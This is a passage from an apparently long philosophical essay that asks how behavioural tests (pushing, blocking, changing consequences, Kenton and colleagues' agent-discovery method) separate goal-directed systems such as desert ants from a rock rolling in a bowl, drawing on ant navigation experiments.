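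Similarly, a gravitational field guides the ball towards the bottom of the bowl. McShea and Babcock conclude that the ball is goal-directed, but only to a low degree, because it is a uniform object in a single field. A dung beetle that rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line is much more goal-directed. It uses nested systems to steer by the light of the Milky Way, and has others for avoiding obstacles, finding mates and regulating its body.

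On this view, the rock and the ant both have goals, so the ball's success when we push it isn't a mistake that needs explaining. The interesting difference between the rock and the ant is one of degree. McShea and Babcock see this as an advantage, because it encourages people to study how simple goal-directedness became complex when life began.

The first problem is that gravity alone doesn't explain where the ball goes. A ball on a level table is in the same field and doesn't return to any particular place, so the shape of the bowl has to count as part of what guides the ball. The second problem is that measuring the degree of goal-directedness requires counting the relevant levels inside the system. If we hide a working thermostat inside the ball, its insides become more complicated but it rolls as before. The thermostat presumably isn't relevant to the rolling, but we know that from how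 the ball works. Babcock and McShea treat persistence and plasticity as typical signs of goal-directedness, not as its definition.

### Changing the target

Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, also counts the ball, though he writes about optimising systems rather than goals. An optimising system tends to move from any of a broad range of configurations, its *basin of attraction*, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. For a ball in a valley, the basin is everywhere in the valley and the target is the bottom. Flint treats the ball and valley together as the system, because he doesn't try to separate what optimises from what it optimises.

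Flint considers the ball a weak case because it can recover from few kinds of disturbance. It still rolls to the bottom if we change its position or speed, but it stops rolling if we turn it into a cube. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can cope with much more, such as a barrier across the slope, which the robot will lift the ball over. Flint sees a continuous range from the ball alone to the ball with a very capable robot.

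His examples of systems that don't optimise are a satellite, which stays in its new orbit if we nudge it, and moving billiard balls, which come to rest in different places if we move one of them. The billiard balls are a less clear example than he suggests. If a configuration includes speeds, "all the balls are at rest" is a small target compared with all the ways they could be moving, and they reach it however often we interfere. Flint allows a target to include many configurations, such as the countless shapes a tree can grow into. So whether the balls count as optimising depends on which outcome we name, as with the thrown ball.

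Flint adds a measure that he calls *retargetability*, which is whether a microscopic change can make the system head just as reliably for a different target. Changing a few memory cells in the robot could make it push the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. No microscopic change will do this to a ball and valley, because someone would have to reshape the ground. A tree is in between, since growing differently shaped leaves would take a change to the genes in all its cells.

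This test distinguishes the thermostat from the bowl much better than Nagel's condition does. A slight turn of a dial makes the room settle at 17°C instead of 20°C, but moving the lowest point of a bowl requires replacing the bowl or hammering it into a different shape. The test isn't perfect, because we could mount the bowl on a motor that tilts it at the press of a button, sending the ball to a new resting place. The ball, bowl, motor and button together would then be retargetable, even though the ball itself hasn't changed.

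Retargeting also provides some evidence about unused options. The altered robot pushes the ball uphill, which it never did before. Because the change was so small, we can reasonably conclude that its motors could have pushed uphill all along. Retargeting would in principle also separate the gifted rock from the ordinary one, because a small change to whatever makes the gifted rock decide to roll would make it float, while no small change would make the ordinary rock float. But the tester would have to find the right change. If she tried a thousand changes and the rock still rolled, it might be an ordinary rock, or she might have missed the right change. She would also be altering the rock's insides, which a behavioural test doesn't allow.

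### Obstacles that a rock can get round

Pushing separates things that return to a place from things that don't. The ball in the bowl, the thermostat and an ant that resumes its walk to the sugar all return, while a satellite and a ball on a level table don't. Pushing can't separate the rock from the ant, because the rock in its bowl returns too.

Blocking is a more promising test, since James's filings never get past the card. But rocks can get past some obstacles. If a ball rolling down the side of a bowl hits a narrow post slightly off centre, it glances off and rolls on to the bottom. If it meets a board slanted across the slope, it rolls along the board and off the lower end. James remarks that a slight deflection at the start would have freed the bubbles from under the jar. An observer who tried only posts and slanted boards could easily conclude that the ball was finding its way round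 them.

A harder obstacle forces a system to move away from its goal first. Suppose we put a C-shaped fence on the side of the bowl, with its opening towards the rim, and set the ball down at rest inside it. The ball rolls to the lowest point inside the fence and stays there, because every way out begins uphill. An ant inside the same fence, with sugar beyond the closed side, can get out by first walking a few steps away from the sugar. James's frog likewise swims down, away from the air, in order to reach it.

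The ball must start from rest, because a ball that arrives with enough speed can roll over a low fence. The bowl must be still, because enough shaking will eventually throw the ball over the fence and down to the bottom. An ant that wandered at random would eventually get out too, so a quick exit is better evidence of a goal than a slow one. We would need experiments to learn how real ants deal with obstacles.

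A system that fails to get out may still have a goal. Tugby discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole where no mouse ever appears. We could say the cat is after a mouse because it would have chased one if one had come out. But it would also have gone to a bowl of cream, and that doesn't show it was crouching there for cream. It might even have ignored the mouse if its owner had offered it salmon at that moment, although it had been waiting for a mouse until then. Woodfield considered adding the condition that no obstacles are present. Tugby points out that if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the claim is then only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it. That is as true of a rock on a shelf, which would reach the floor if the shelf weren't there, as of an ant in a sealed jar.

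If the ant leaves the fence, it has done something a rock at rest cannot do. But the fence has also changed the ant's surroundings. A cleaner test would keep the path the same and change only what the ant finds at the end.

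## Changing what an action brings about

If an ant does something because of what the action achieves, it should do something else once the action stops achieving it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this idea precise by defining an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues contrast the firm with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a water pipe, but wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

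The later rounds of *The Intentional Agency Experiment* use a similar idea, in that the tester tells the system that its last choice cannot succeed. Kenton and colleagues instead make a real change in the world, which the system can discover for itself. They also think their test handles small decisions better than comparing description lengths, because even a choice between left and right can change when its consequences do.

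### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It heads left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite square. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square.

The model has three ordinary variables: which way the mouse heads, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each one affects the next. Each also has a *mechanism variable*, which sets how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism is the mouse's policy for its heading, the slipperiness of the ice, p, for where it ends up, and the cheese's usual location, q, for whether it gets the cheese.

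A mouse that heads right gets the cheese if it goes right and the cheese is there, or if it slides left and the cheese is there instead. Its chance of success is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Heading left succeeds with probability 0.30. If we move the cheese so that q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the success probabilities of heading left and heading right swap, so a mouse that knows about the move should start heading left.

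| Chance of going as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it heads right | Success if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In the third row, the ice is so slippery that the mouse should head away from the cheese to slide towards it. A mouse that simply likes the right-hand side would head right in all four rows, and in the first row it would be indistinguishable from a mouse that wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' MEG score covers only the conditions in which the tester observes the system, but they suggest that interventions like these might separate true goals from ones that merely happen to predict behaviour.

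Whether the mouse can adapt to a change depends on which kind of variable we change. Suppose we put the mouse on the ice day after day, and it can learn only from earlier trials. If we shove it to the left once, we set an ordinary variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. If we move the cheese for every trial, we change a mechanism, and we can wait for the mouse's behaviour to settle before recording its new policy.

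We find out which mechanisms the policy responds to by changing one at a time and holding the others fixed. This mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese. Kenton and colleagues then work out what it wants by breaking links in the model.

We can test whether the mouse cares about being in a particular square for its own sake by handing out cheese on half the trials, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. Nothing in the model comes after the cheese, so within the model the cheese can't be a means to anything else.

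We can test whether the mouse chooses its heading for the sake of the effects by setting p to 0.5, so that it is equally likely to end up on either side whichever way it heads. Moving the cheese should then make no difference to its policy. If the policy still changes, something other than those effects must be causing the change. A mouse that passes this test has made a *decision*, in Kenton and colleagues' terms, and the cheese is its goal.

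Real animals may fail the check even when they seem to have a goal. An ant circling a sealed jar can't get at the sugar inside whatever it does, but if we slid the sugar to the other side of the jar, the ant might well follow. The check would count this against the ant, although most people would say it was after the sugar. Kenton and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that agents always do what is best for their goals and never switch between equally good policies without a reason.

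### Tilting the bowl

The rock in the bowl is a harder case than the rock in the pipe, which does nothing, because it moves and seems to adapt. Suppose the bowl is part of a sphere of radius 50 cm, and the rock is resting at the bottom in syrup. If we tilt the bowl by 10 degrees, the lowest point shifts about 9 cm along the surface, and the rock creeps over to it. A sceptic could say that we moved the lowest point and the rock followed it, just as the mouse followed the cheese.

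But tilting the bowl changes where rolling leads and also changes the slope under the rock, which pushes the rock in a new direction. We need to change one without the other.

Suppose we put the bowl on a platform that rises by exactly as much as the rock descends. The slope under the rock stays the same, but rolling no longer takes the rock any lower. If the rock rolled in order to be low, tilting the bowl should now make no difference, just as moving the cheese makes no difference to a mouse that can't control where it slides. But the rock still rolls to the new lowest point. Its response to the tilt therefore doesn't depend on what rolling achieves, so it fails the check.

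We can even make rolling counterproductive. A rock that starts 10 cm from the lowest point of the level bowl is about 1 cm above it. If the platform rises 2 cm for every centimetre that the rock descends, the rock finishes 1 cm higher than it started. A rock that wanted to lower its gravitational energy would do better to stay put, and better still to climb towards the rim, because the platform would then sink. The rock creeps to the bottom as before. (With k = 0.5 per second, the platform's acceleration changes the rock's effective weight by only about 0.2% once both are moving.)

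The sceptic could reply that the rock wants to be at the bottom of the bowl, however high the bowl is. We could then build a machine that lifts the rock back to the side whenever it rolls to the bottom, but puts it at the bottom permanently if it ever floats. The rock would keep rolling down and being lifted back.

The sceptic could still say that the rock's only goal is to move as gravity and syrup make it move. This goal concerns the action itself, so we can't test it by changing what the action brings about. Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes it, because a goal has to be about something that the action affects. MacDermott and colleagues can also exclude a system's own actions from its candidate goals. They point out that otherwise, with enough freedom in choosing goals, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score.

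This makes real progress on the problem of complicated goals. The definition allows long or strange goals but requires behaviour to change when its consequences change. The sceptic can't meet that requirement by finding a goal that fits the rock's path.

With the machine, we could also tell the ordinary rock from the gifted one. If the gifted rock had been rolling only to get to the bottom, it would start floating once it knew what the machine did. But it might have to float at least once to find out. A gifted rock that never tried floating would keep rolling, and we would mistake it for an ordinary one.

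Moving an ant's sugar can accidentally do the same thing as tilting the rock's bowl. The ant may follow the sugar only because the smell moved too, and the smell may steer the ant much as the slope steers the rock. A better test would leave the smell where it is and change what the ant gets when it arrives.

### Chicks that chased their food away

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) built a setup for chicks much like the rising platform. He trained 40 hungry chicks to eat from a cup in a narrow runway. He then made the cup move whenever a chick moved, in the same direction.

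For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking further than usual. For the other 20, it moved twice as far as they did. If a chick in this group started 7.6 cm from the cup and walked 7.6 cm towards it, the cup would end up 15.2 cm away from the chick. If the chick walked 7.6 cm in the opposite direction, the cup would catch up with it.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute for each trial. For half of each group the cup moved alone, and for the other half the visible surroundings moved with it.

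| How far the cup moved | Success when only the cup moved | Success when the surroundings moved too |
|---|---|---|
| Half as far as the chick | 99% | 94% |
| Twice as far as the chick | 35% | 22% |

The chicks in the bottom row kept chasing the cup away. When Hershberger switched the machinery off, all four groups reached the cup on at least 96% of trials, so neither weak legs nor a lack of interest in food can explain the failures.

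The chicks resemble the rock on the rising platform if we judge them by those failures. They walked forwards even though this took them further from the food. Hershberger concluded that an ordinary approach is an automatic process that brings what the animal sees into line with what it intends to see. This process works only while walking towards something brings it closer.

A hungry chick that chases a food cup is presumably after food, even if it fails the test. These chicks were at most two weeks old and had hardly walked anywhere before. Some of those with the reversed cup also did better than the averages suggest, succeeding four times in a row and so earning a longer starting distance. Failing the test is therefore fairly weak evidence that a system has no goal, though passing it is stronger evidence that a system has one.

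Psychologists test older animals in a similar way. According to *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, an action classically counts as goal-directed if it depends on both the current value of the goal and the causal link between the action and its outcome. In *Controlling one's world*, experimenters taught marmosets two actions that earned different juices, then broke this link for one action by giving out its juice for free. The marmosets could still perform that action but no longer needed to, and they did it less.

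Psychologists say that an animal has a habit if it keeps performing an action after a change in what the action brings about. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* gives the example of a rat that keeps pressing a lever. The rat differs from a rock because it learned to press the lever by getting something for it. But if we observe only what happens after the change, we see both the rat and the rock carry on as before.

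### A thermostat wired to a cooler

A system can adapt to a change only if it can detect it. Vaniver remarked that an ant, unlike a rock, has sensors, so we could ask how the ant would behave if it sensed something different. A rock therefore can't pass the test, which seems fair, because a thing that can't register consequences can hardly act for the sake of them. If a mouse or an ant fails, however, the tester has to make sure that it didn't fail only because it hadn't detected the change.

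Learning can take a while even in the simple mouse example. After we move the cheese, heading right fails 70% of the time, up from 30%. Suppose the mouse starts with even odds that the cheese has moved and keeps heading right while it finds out. Each failure multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, and each success divides them by the same amount. The mouse needs four more failures than successes to reach odds of about 30 to 1, which takes ten trials on average. A tester who stopped after three trials could easily fail a sensible mouse.

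Some systems never learn. Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a heater so that it cools the room. When the room is cold, the thermostat turns the heater on, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat leaves it on. Because it doesn't adapt, it isn't an agent by their definition. But if its designers had known what the heater would do, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent.

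For ants, evolution could take the place of the designers. In the comments on an online summary of *Discovering Agents*, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. One of the paper's authors replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as does the ant. The author thought that a human would be a "proper agent", meaning an agent in its own right, but that the ant probably wouldn't quite qualify.

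Including the creation process lets the ant pass, but then the test is no longer about what the ant does. Suppose a plumber blocks a pipe with a rock that she chose for its size. If the pipe had been wider, she would have chosen a bigger rock, so the rock and the plumber together pass the test. An identical rock that fell into an identical pipe by chance fails it. Watching or pushing the two rocks would not reveal the difference, because they differ only in how they got there. Similarly, to credit an ant with evolution's ability to adapt, we need to know how ants came to behave as they do, or observe ants over many generations.

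In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat these cases as differences of degree. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, whereas a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. The researchers suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts to each kind of change. This would let us credit an individual ant for what it learns in its lifetime without ignoring how its species has adapted.

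### Variables chosen in advance

According to the abstract of the published version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". Both conditions matter for the rock and the ant.

Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to show how much the result depends on which variables the model includes. If the model includes the designer's blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the method identifies the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as its goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the method identifies the thermometer itself as the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. They see no contradiction, since somebody did decide to make that thermometer, but we have to know about that person to interpret the second result correctly.

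The tester also has to say which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues object that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. They show that we can write essentially the same causal model of a mouse with or without mechanism variables, and that the method finds an agent only in the version that has them.

Carey raised a similar worry, and the author replied that repeated trials provide a natural division, because a policy can change between trials while the ordinary variables take new values in each one. This works well for a mouse that learns slowly. Roman Leventov, another commenter, objected that people can change their policy in response to a single event, which makes the division much less clear.

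Kenton and colleagues assume, among other things, that only decisions respond to their consequences in the way the checks test for. They use this assumption to prove that the method never classifies anything else as a decision, and they acknowledge that without their assumptions it might. Using the method to find out whether a rock makes decisions therefore means assuming a good part of the answer.

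The tester also still supplies the list of possible actions. *Agency from a causal perspective* first requires that an agent be free to choose between a set of options, and then considers whether it adapts. But a list that is too long does less harm here than it did with MEG. Adding "float" to the rock's list doesn't change the result of this test, because the rock keeps rolling whatever rolling brings about.

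A list that leaves something out can be more misleading. If the tester records only whether the mouse moves, and not which way, a mouse that switches from right to left will seem not to have responded. If the list includes direction, the switch shows that the mouse can head left when the cheese is usually on the left, but not that it could have done so while the cheese was still on the right.

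## What experiments on ants show

Biologists have run versions of most of these tests on ants, most often on *Cataglyphis fortis*, a desert ant that lives on the salt pans of Tunisia. Each ant forages alone for insects that have died in the heat. According to *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants* (2026), a trip can cover more than a kilometre and last over an hour, and it ends at a nest entrance that is usually hard to see. An ant that carries a crumb straight back to the nest looks as if it is trying to get home.

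### A running total

The ant finds its way by *path integration*, which means that it keeps a running total of how far it has gone in each direction. If its steps have lengths s₁, s₂ and so on, and their compass directions are θ₁, θ₂ and so on (measured clockwise from north), then its position relative to the nest is

east: Σ sᵢ sin θᵢ, north: Σ sᵢ cos θᵢ.

Reversing both signs gives the *home vector*, the straight line back to the nest. For example, an ant 6 m east and 8 m north of its nest has a home vector of 6 m west and 8 m south, which is a 10 m walk however long the way out was. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the ant gets its directions from the sky, the earth's magnetic field and the wind, and its distances from its strides and the ground moving past its eyes. The ant also remembers the vector once it is home, and reverses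 it to return to the food.

If an experimenter picks up an ant and moves it, the ant's vector no longer leads to the nest. Wehner, Gallizzi and colleagues (2002), in *Calibration processes in desert ant navigation*, put a feeder 5 m south of a nest and carried each ant that reached it 7.5 m to the east in a covered tube. Once released, the ants ran north to where the nest would have been if nobody had moved them, instead of toward the real nest, and then began to search. An ant searches in loops that grow but keep returning to the place where it expected the nest. Most of these ants eventually found the real nest.

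If we moved a rock sideways in a large bowl, it would roll to the actual lowest point. So the rock does better than the ant on plasticity and persistence, at least until the ant starts searching.

The ant does even worse if we put it down beside the nest. Voegeli and colleagues report that when experimenters catch ants at a feeder and release them at the nest entrance, amid the smell of the nest and the traffic of other ants, they hurry away in the direction that would have taken them home from the feeder. A rock put down at the bottom of a bowl, by contrast, stays there. In one such experiment, with the feeder 8 m away, all 15 ants hurried off this way, including one that stumbled into the hole and came straight out again. Only being inside the nest resets the total to zero.

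Andel and Wehner (2004), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis*, had ants repeat a familiar route home, marked by landmarks, without resetting their totals. After two runs in a row along a 10 m route, the total would place the ant 10 m past its nest. The ants then ran away from home. Andel and Wehner conclude that the ants don't know, for example, that the nest is always south of the feeder, and only follow the current total.

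The ant's search begins when its vector has run out, which is hard to explain if its goal is to use up the vector rather than to reach the nest. A sceptic could reply that the ant is just following a routine, which is to use up the vector and then walk in loops until it is inside the nest. That is a fair description of what the ant does, but it is also roughly the routine we would give to a machine that we wanted to get home.

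The running total does separate the ant from the rock in one respect, because it makes the ant's behaviour depend on its past. Two ants at the same spot will set off in different directions if they have come from different feeders, whereas two identical rocks released from rest at the same spot will roll the same way. Buehlmann, Fernandes and Graham (2018) found that homing ants also slow down as they near the goal, and that the slowing depends on the proportion of the vector they have completed. An ant with 1 m to go should therefore be slower on a 10 m run, which is 90% complete, than on a 2 m run, which is 50% complete. The rock in syrup also slows down, but its speed depends only on how far it is from the bottom.

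### Stilts and stumps

Experimenters can deliberately make a stored record wrong. In *The Ant Odometer* (2006), Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf suspected that ants measure distance with something like a step counter. They had ants walk 10 m along a channel from the nest to a feeder. There they glued pig bristles to the legs of some ants to make stilts, and cut the legs of others short. They gave each ant some food, put it in a parallel channel and noted where it stopped running and started to search for the nest. They then returned the ants to the nest and tested them again on a later trip, when their legs were the same length on the way out and the way back.

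| Legs | Average stride | Distance at which the ant searched | Distance on the later trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13.0 mm | 10.20 m | not tested again |
| Stilts | 14.8 mm | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 8.6 mm | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

(The distances are medians for 25 ants each. The strides come from filming other ants.)

Ten metres is about 770 normal strides. The same number of strides would cover about 6.6 m on stumps and 11.4 m on stilts, so a simple step count predicts the undershoot fairly well but only part of the overshoot. Wittlinger and colleagues get a better prediction for the stilts, 14.25 m, by assuming that the ants walked faster and so took longer strides. That assumption doesn't quite fit the measured speeds, because the ants on stilts walked slightly slower than normal ants. Still, the alternatives are worse. If the ants had been timing their walk, those on stilts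 should have stopped at about 9.4 m, short of the nest.

Lengthening a rock makes no comparable difference. If we glue bristles to the rock in syrup, it may move more slowly, but it will still reach the bottom, because it doesn't rely on a record of an earlier trip.

A clockwork car relies on something like a record. If we set it to stop after a certain number of wheel turns and then fit larger wheels, it will overshoot just as the ants did, and few people would say that it wanted to get anywhere. So the overshoot alone is not evidence of a goal. If we chose the ants' goal only by how well it fits their behaviour, we would even prefer "take 770 strides" to "reach the nest". Going by their average stride, the ants on stumps took about 670 strides before they started searching. That is 13% too few strides, but the distance they covered was more than 40% short of the distance to the nest. However,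 the car stops after its last wheel turn, while an ant that has finished its strides turns round and paces back and forth around the spot.

### Simon's beach

An ant can walk straight home across a bare salt pan, but most ants live on rougher ground. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, the American social scientist Herbert Simon describes an ant crossing an uneven beach. It climbs a steep dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Drawn on paper, its path is irregular and hard to describe, and could be mistaken for the track of a skier or a sailing boat. Simon hypothesised that most of this complexity comes from the beach. The ant may need only a general sense of where home is and a few rules, such as trying to go round anything it can't cross.

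Simon's example is a warning against inferring complicated goals from complicated paths. A goal detailed enough to fit every bend in the ant's path would mostly describe the pebbles. A rock that tumbles down a bumpy beach leaves a crooked track for much the same reason. *How a salt pan ant Cataglyphis fortis navigates artificially complex environments* (2025) describes an experiment with a rough equivalent of Simon's beach, in which eight metal barriers, each a metre long, stood between a nest and a feeder 10 m away. Someone who saw only the track of an ant coming home, and not the barriers, might think that zigzagging was one of the ant's goals.

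### Barriers on the way home

Simon also thought that an ant deals with obstacles as it comes to them, which makes it "easy to trap him into deep detours". Biologists' experiments on how ants cope with such detours are the closest real counterpart to blocking an ant's route to sugar.

Schmidt, Collett and Dillier (1992), in *How desert ants cope with enforced detours on their way home*, caught ants at a feeding place 25 m from the nest and released them in a separate test area, 2 m or 12 m in front of a wide barrier. After going round it, the ants took a new course that closely matched their home vector as updated for the detour, rather than resuming their old compass direction. A rock that slides off the end of a slanted board in a bowl also takes a new course towards the bottom, but it needs no record of the detour because the slope sets its direction. Nothing at the destination could have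 been guiding the ants, because their nest was not in the test area.

An obstacle is harder to get round when it makes the ant move away from home. Bisch-Knaden and Wehner (2001), in *Egocentric information helps desert ants to navigate around familiar obstacles*, put a V-shaped barrier with 6 m arms between a nest and a feeder 13 m away, with the tip towards the feeder. The ants could climb over it on the way out, but smooth tape stopped them on the way back. On their first trip home they tried repeatedly to cross it and ran back and forth until they got round one end. After more trips they went round without hesitating.

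Suppose we put the same barrier in a huge round bowl whose lowest point is at the nest. A rock creeping down from the feeder would slide about 4 m along one arm and stop at the point on the arm closest to the nest. The remaining 2 m lead slightly uphill, from about 6.9 m to 7.2 m from the nest. The rock would stay there, like William James's iron filings behind their card, but the ants kept going.

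The ants' early success could have been luck, since an ant that keeps running back and forth will eventually reach an end of the barrier. Their later runs show that they had learned something fairly rigid. Bisch-Knaden and Wehner took trained ants that had already used up their home vectors and released them at an identical barrier 250 m away. When they rotated this barrier by 45 degrees, the course the ants took after passing its end rotated by almost as much. The ants had apparently learned to turn by a certain angle after walking along the barrier, not to head in a certain compass direction. *Ant Navigation* makes a similar point about landmarks, which ants use as cues for when to do what, not as a map of where they are. A rock that slid off the rotated barrier would follow the slope, regardless of its earlier descents.

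Even after long training, ants coming from the feeder ran to a point near the tip of the V and then along the arm, never straight across to the end, which would have been shorter. They probably didn't notice the barrier until they were close, because it was sand-coloured and only 5 cm high, so the longer route may not be a failure to choose the best action. In *The Guidance of Desert Ants by Extended Landmarks*, Collett, Collett and Wehner (2001) used a wall 50 cm high, and 8 of the 11 ants whose training runs they recorded headed directly for its end.

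### When the usual route stops working

Getting round a barrier shows that an ant can reach its destination by another path. It does not show that the ant changes its behaviour when that behaviour stops working, which the changed-consequence test requires.

Wehner and colleagues' displacement experiment becomes a test of this kind when it is repeated on the same ants. They moved each ant from the feeder to the same release point 18 to 55 times in a day. Each time, following the home vector took the ant to empty ground, and the nest was about 56 degrees to one side of its course. An ant that had learned this could have gone straight home. Instead, the ants' courses shifted towards the nest by only 9.6 degrees on average, mostly within the first three or four trips. Their searches also shifted towards the nest, but no ant learned to run straight to it.

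This is a poor result, but the ants may not have been able to do much better. Voegeli and colleagues explain that the vector an ant uses to reach food is always the reverse of its home vector, so a correction to one changes the other. If an ant turned its home course by the full 56 degrees, it would miss the feeder by nearly 5 m on its next trip out. A small correction and a longer search may be a reasonable compromise for an animal that can't store the two vectors separately. After a single trip straight home from the feeder, the ants' courses moved back towards the original direction.

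The rock would again do better than an ant on the first trip, since it would roll straight to the bottom, but it would roll the same way on its fiftieth trip.

Ants respond much more strongly to falling into a hole. *Rapid Aversive and Memory Trace Learning during Route Navigation in Desert Ants* (Wystrach, Buehlmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that ants quickly change a familiar route to avoid a pit trap. They learn to associate the views they saw shortly before the fall with the fall itself, and turn aside when they see those views on the next trip. *Desert Ants Learn to Avoid Pitfall Traps While Foraging* (Bar, Marom and colleagues, 2022) reports that ants fell into pits on the way to food less as they gained experience. When the experimenters added or removed pits, the ants soon adjusted, although their paths remained longer than expected after the pits were removed.

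If we cut a hole in the side of a bowl, a rock that rolls into the hole once will do so every time. The ants may turn automatically when they see a particular view, but the view makes them turn only because of what happened the last time they kept walking. This is quite close to Larry Wright's requirement that a system act because of what its behaviour tends to bring about.

Ants also adjust when a route they know stops leading them home. In *Running paths to nowhere* (2019), Wystrach, Schwarz and colleagues had *Melophorus bagoti*, an Australian desert ant, repeat a familiar stretch of the way home without getting into the nest. They concluded that the ants change how much weight they give to different cues as they go.

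An experiment by Voegeli and colleagues resembles the second round of the Intentional Agency Experiment, in which the tester rules out the system's first choice. They taught 60 ants to visit feeder A, 4.5 m from the nest, and feeder B, 5.7 m from it in a different direction. Then they removed both feeders, let each ant walk to where A had been, and opened a side channel there that led towards B in one direction and away from it in the other. Forty of the 60 ants made their first U-turn on B's side. If the ants had picked a side at random, 40 or more would have turned there less than 1% of the time. Seventeen other ants that knew only feeder A split eight to one side and nine to the other.

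None of the ants had walked from A to B before, but they didn't need a map to do it. The route from A to B is the vector for B minus the vector for A, so an ant that is still keeping its running total at A only has to recall the vector for B. Even so, when the first place failed, the ants switched to another where they had found food. A rock wouldn't do this. Suppose a bowl has two dips, and we fill the one where the rock usually comes to rest with plaster. The rock will roll to the other dip only if that is downhill.

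### Weaker sugar than expected

Experimenters can also change the consequences by leaving the food where it is and making it worse. *Positive and negative incentive contrasts lead to relative value perception in ants* (Wendt, Strunk and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment of this kind on 829 black garden ants (*Lasius niger*). Each ant made two visits to a drop of sugar water at one of twelve strengths, from 0.1 to 2 moles of sugar per litre. On the third visit, every ant found a drop of the same medium strength, 0.5 moles per litre.

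Ants that had got used to the weakest sugar accepted this drop more readily than ants that had found 0.5 all along. Ants that had got used to 1.5 or 2 accepted it less readily, meaning they more often broke off within three seconds or refused to fill up. In another experiment, food that ants had received from others inside the nest also affected how they valued the food they found later. Oberhauser, Wendt and Czaczkes (2020) report in *Trail Pheromone Does Not Modulate Subjective Reward Evaluation in Lasius niger Ants* that a scent trail left by other ants had no such effect. A rock has no comparable response, since it rolls down a shallow bowl the same way whether or not it has been in a steep one.

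The ants evidently compared what they found with what they had found before. But Wendt and colleagues measured this at the drop, after the ants had already walked there, so it doesn't show that they walked there for the sake of the sugar. In fact, 97% of the ants completed both training visits and came back for the third, even though some had been getting sugar 20 times weaker than others had. (The colonies had gone four days without food, so even weak sugar may have been worth the trip.)

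Psychologists deal with this problem by changing the value of the reward outside the task and then watching whether the animal still goes to get it. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes giving rats the food along with an injection that makes them ill, then testing whether they still run the maze that used to lead to it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), experimenters let mice fill up on the flavour they had been earning by pressing a lever. Mice with only a little training then pressed less than they did after filling up on another flavour, although pressing earned nothing in either test. Experimenters could make a particular scented sugar unpleasant to ants inside the nest and see whether they still walked to the feeder that supplied it. None of the ant experiments above includes this step, so they don't show whether an ant sets out because of the sugar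 or because it has a stored vector and is hungry.

### Whether the ant's failures make it like a rock

If passing meant always getting to the right place after a push, the rock would pass and the ant would often fail. The ant runs past its nest entrance, and it can end up 5 m beyond the nest when its legs have been lengthened with pig bristles. But it makes these mistakes because it relies on a record of an earlier journey, and the rock avoids them only because it has no such record. The rock fails the tests that call for a change of behaviour after something goes wrong. In those tests, the ants learned to get round barriers and avoid pits, and most turned towards a second feeder when the first was missing.

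The ant's failures make it look more like a simple robot. Simon suggested that a machine of about the same size, with similar senses and a few rules for dealing with obstacles, might behave much as an ant does. With a step counter, a compass and a way to learn from pits, such a machine could well pass and fail the same tests. Anyone who concludes from these experiments that the ant has a goal should then conclude that the machine has one too. That seems acceptable, since a behavioural test isn't supposed to depend on what a thing is made of.

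The ants' goal seems more likely to be the nest than the vector. When Wehner and colleagues moved ants 10 m from the feeder, the ants had great difficulty finding the nest again, and some kept searching for half an hour or more, long after they had travelled the full length of their vectors.

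## Reading the action set from the body

The biologists who carried ants around and put barriers in their way could see that an ant had six working legs, so they never had to prove that it could have walked in another direction. Vaniver suggested that people deal with the rock in the same way, by seeing that it has no actuators that would let it float and inferring that floating was never an option.

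This kind of evidence can distinguish things that behave identically. A gifted rock, which could float but always rolls, behaves like an ordinary one. But if it needs some mechanism to float, we might find the mechanism by cutting the rock open. Suppose an inspection would find it 95% of the time. The inspection would find nothing in any ordinary rock but would miss the mechanism in only 5% of gifted ones, so finding nothing makes the odds that the rock is ordinary 20 times higher. Watching the rock could raise the odds that far only if gifted rocks sometimes floated by mistake.

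### From legs to options

The inference feels immediate, but it has three steps:

1. List the parts that could change the system's motion or its surroundings.
2. Find out what drives each part.
3. Work out what the parts could achieve in these particular surroundings.

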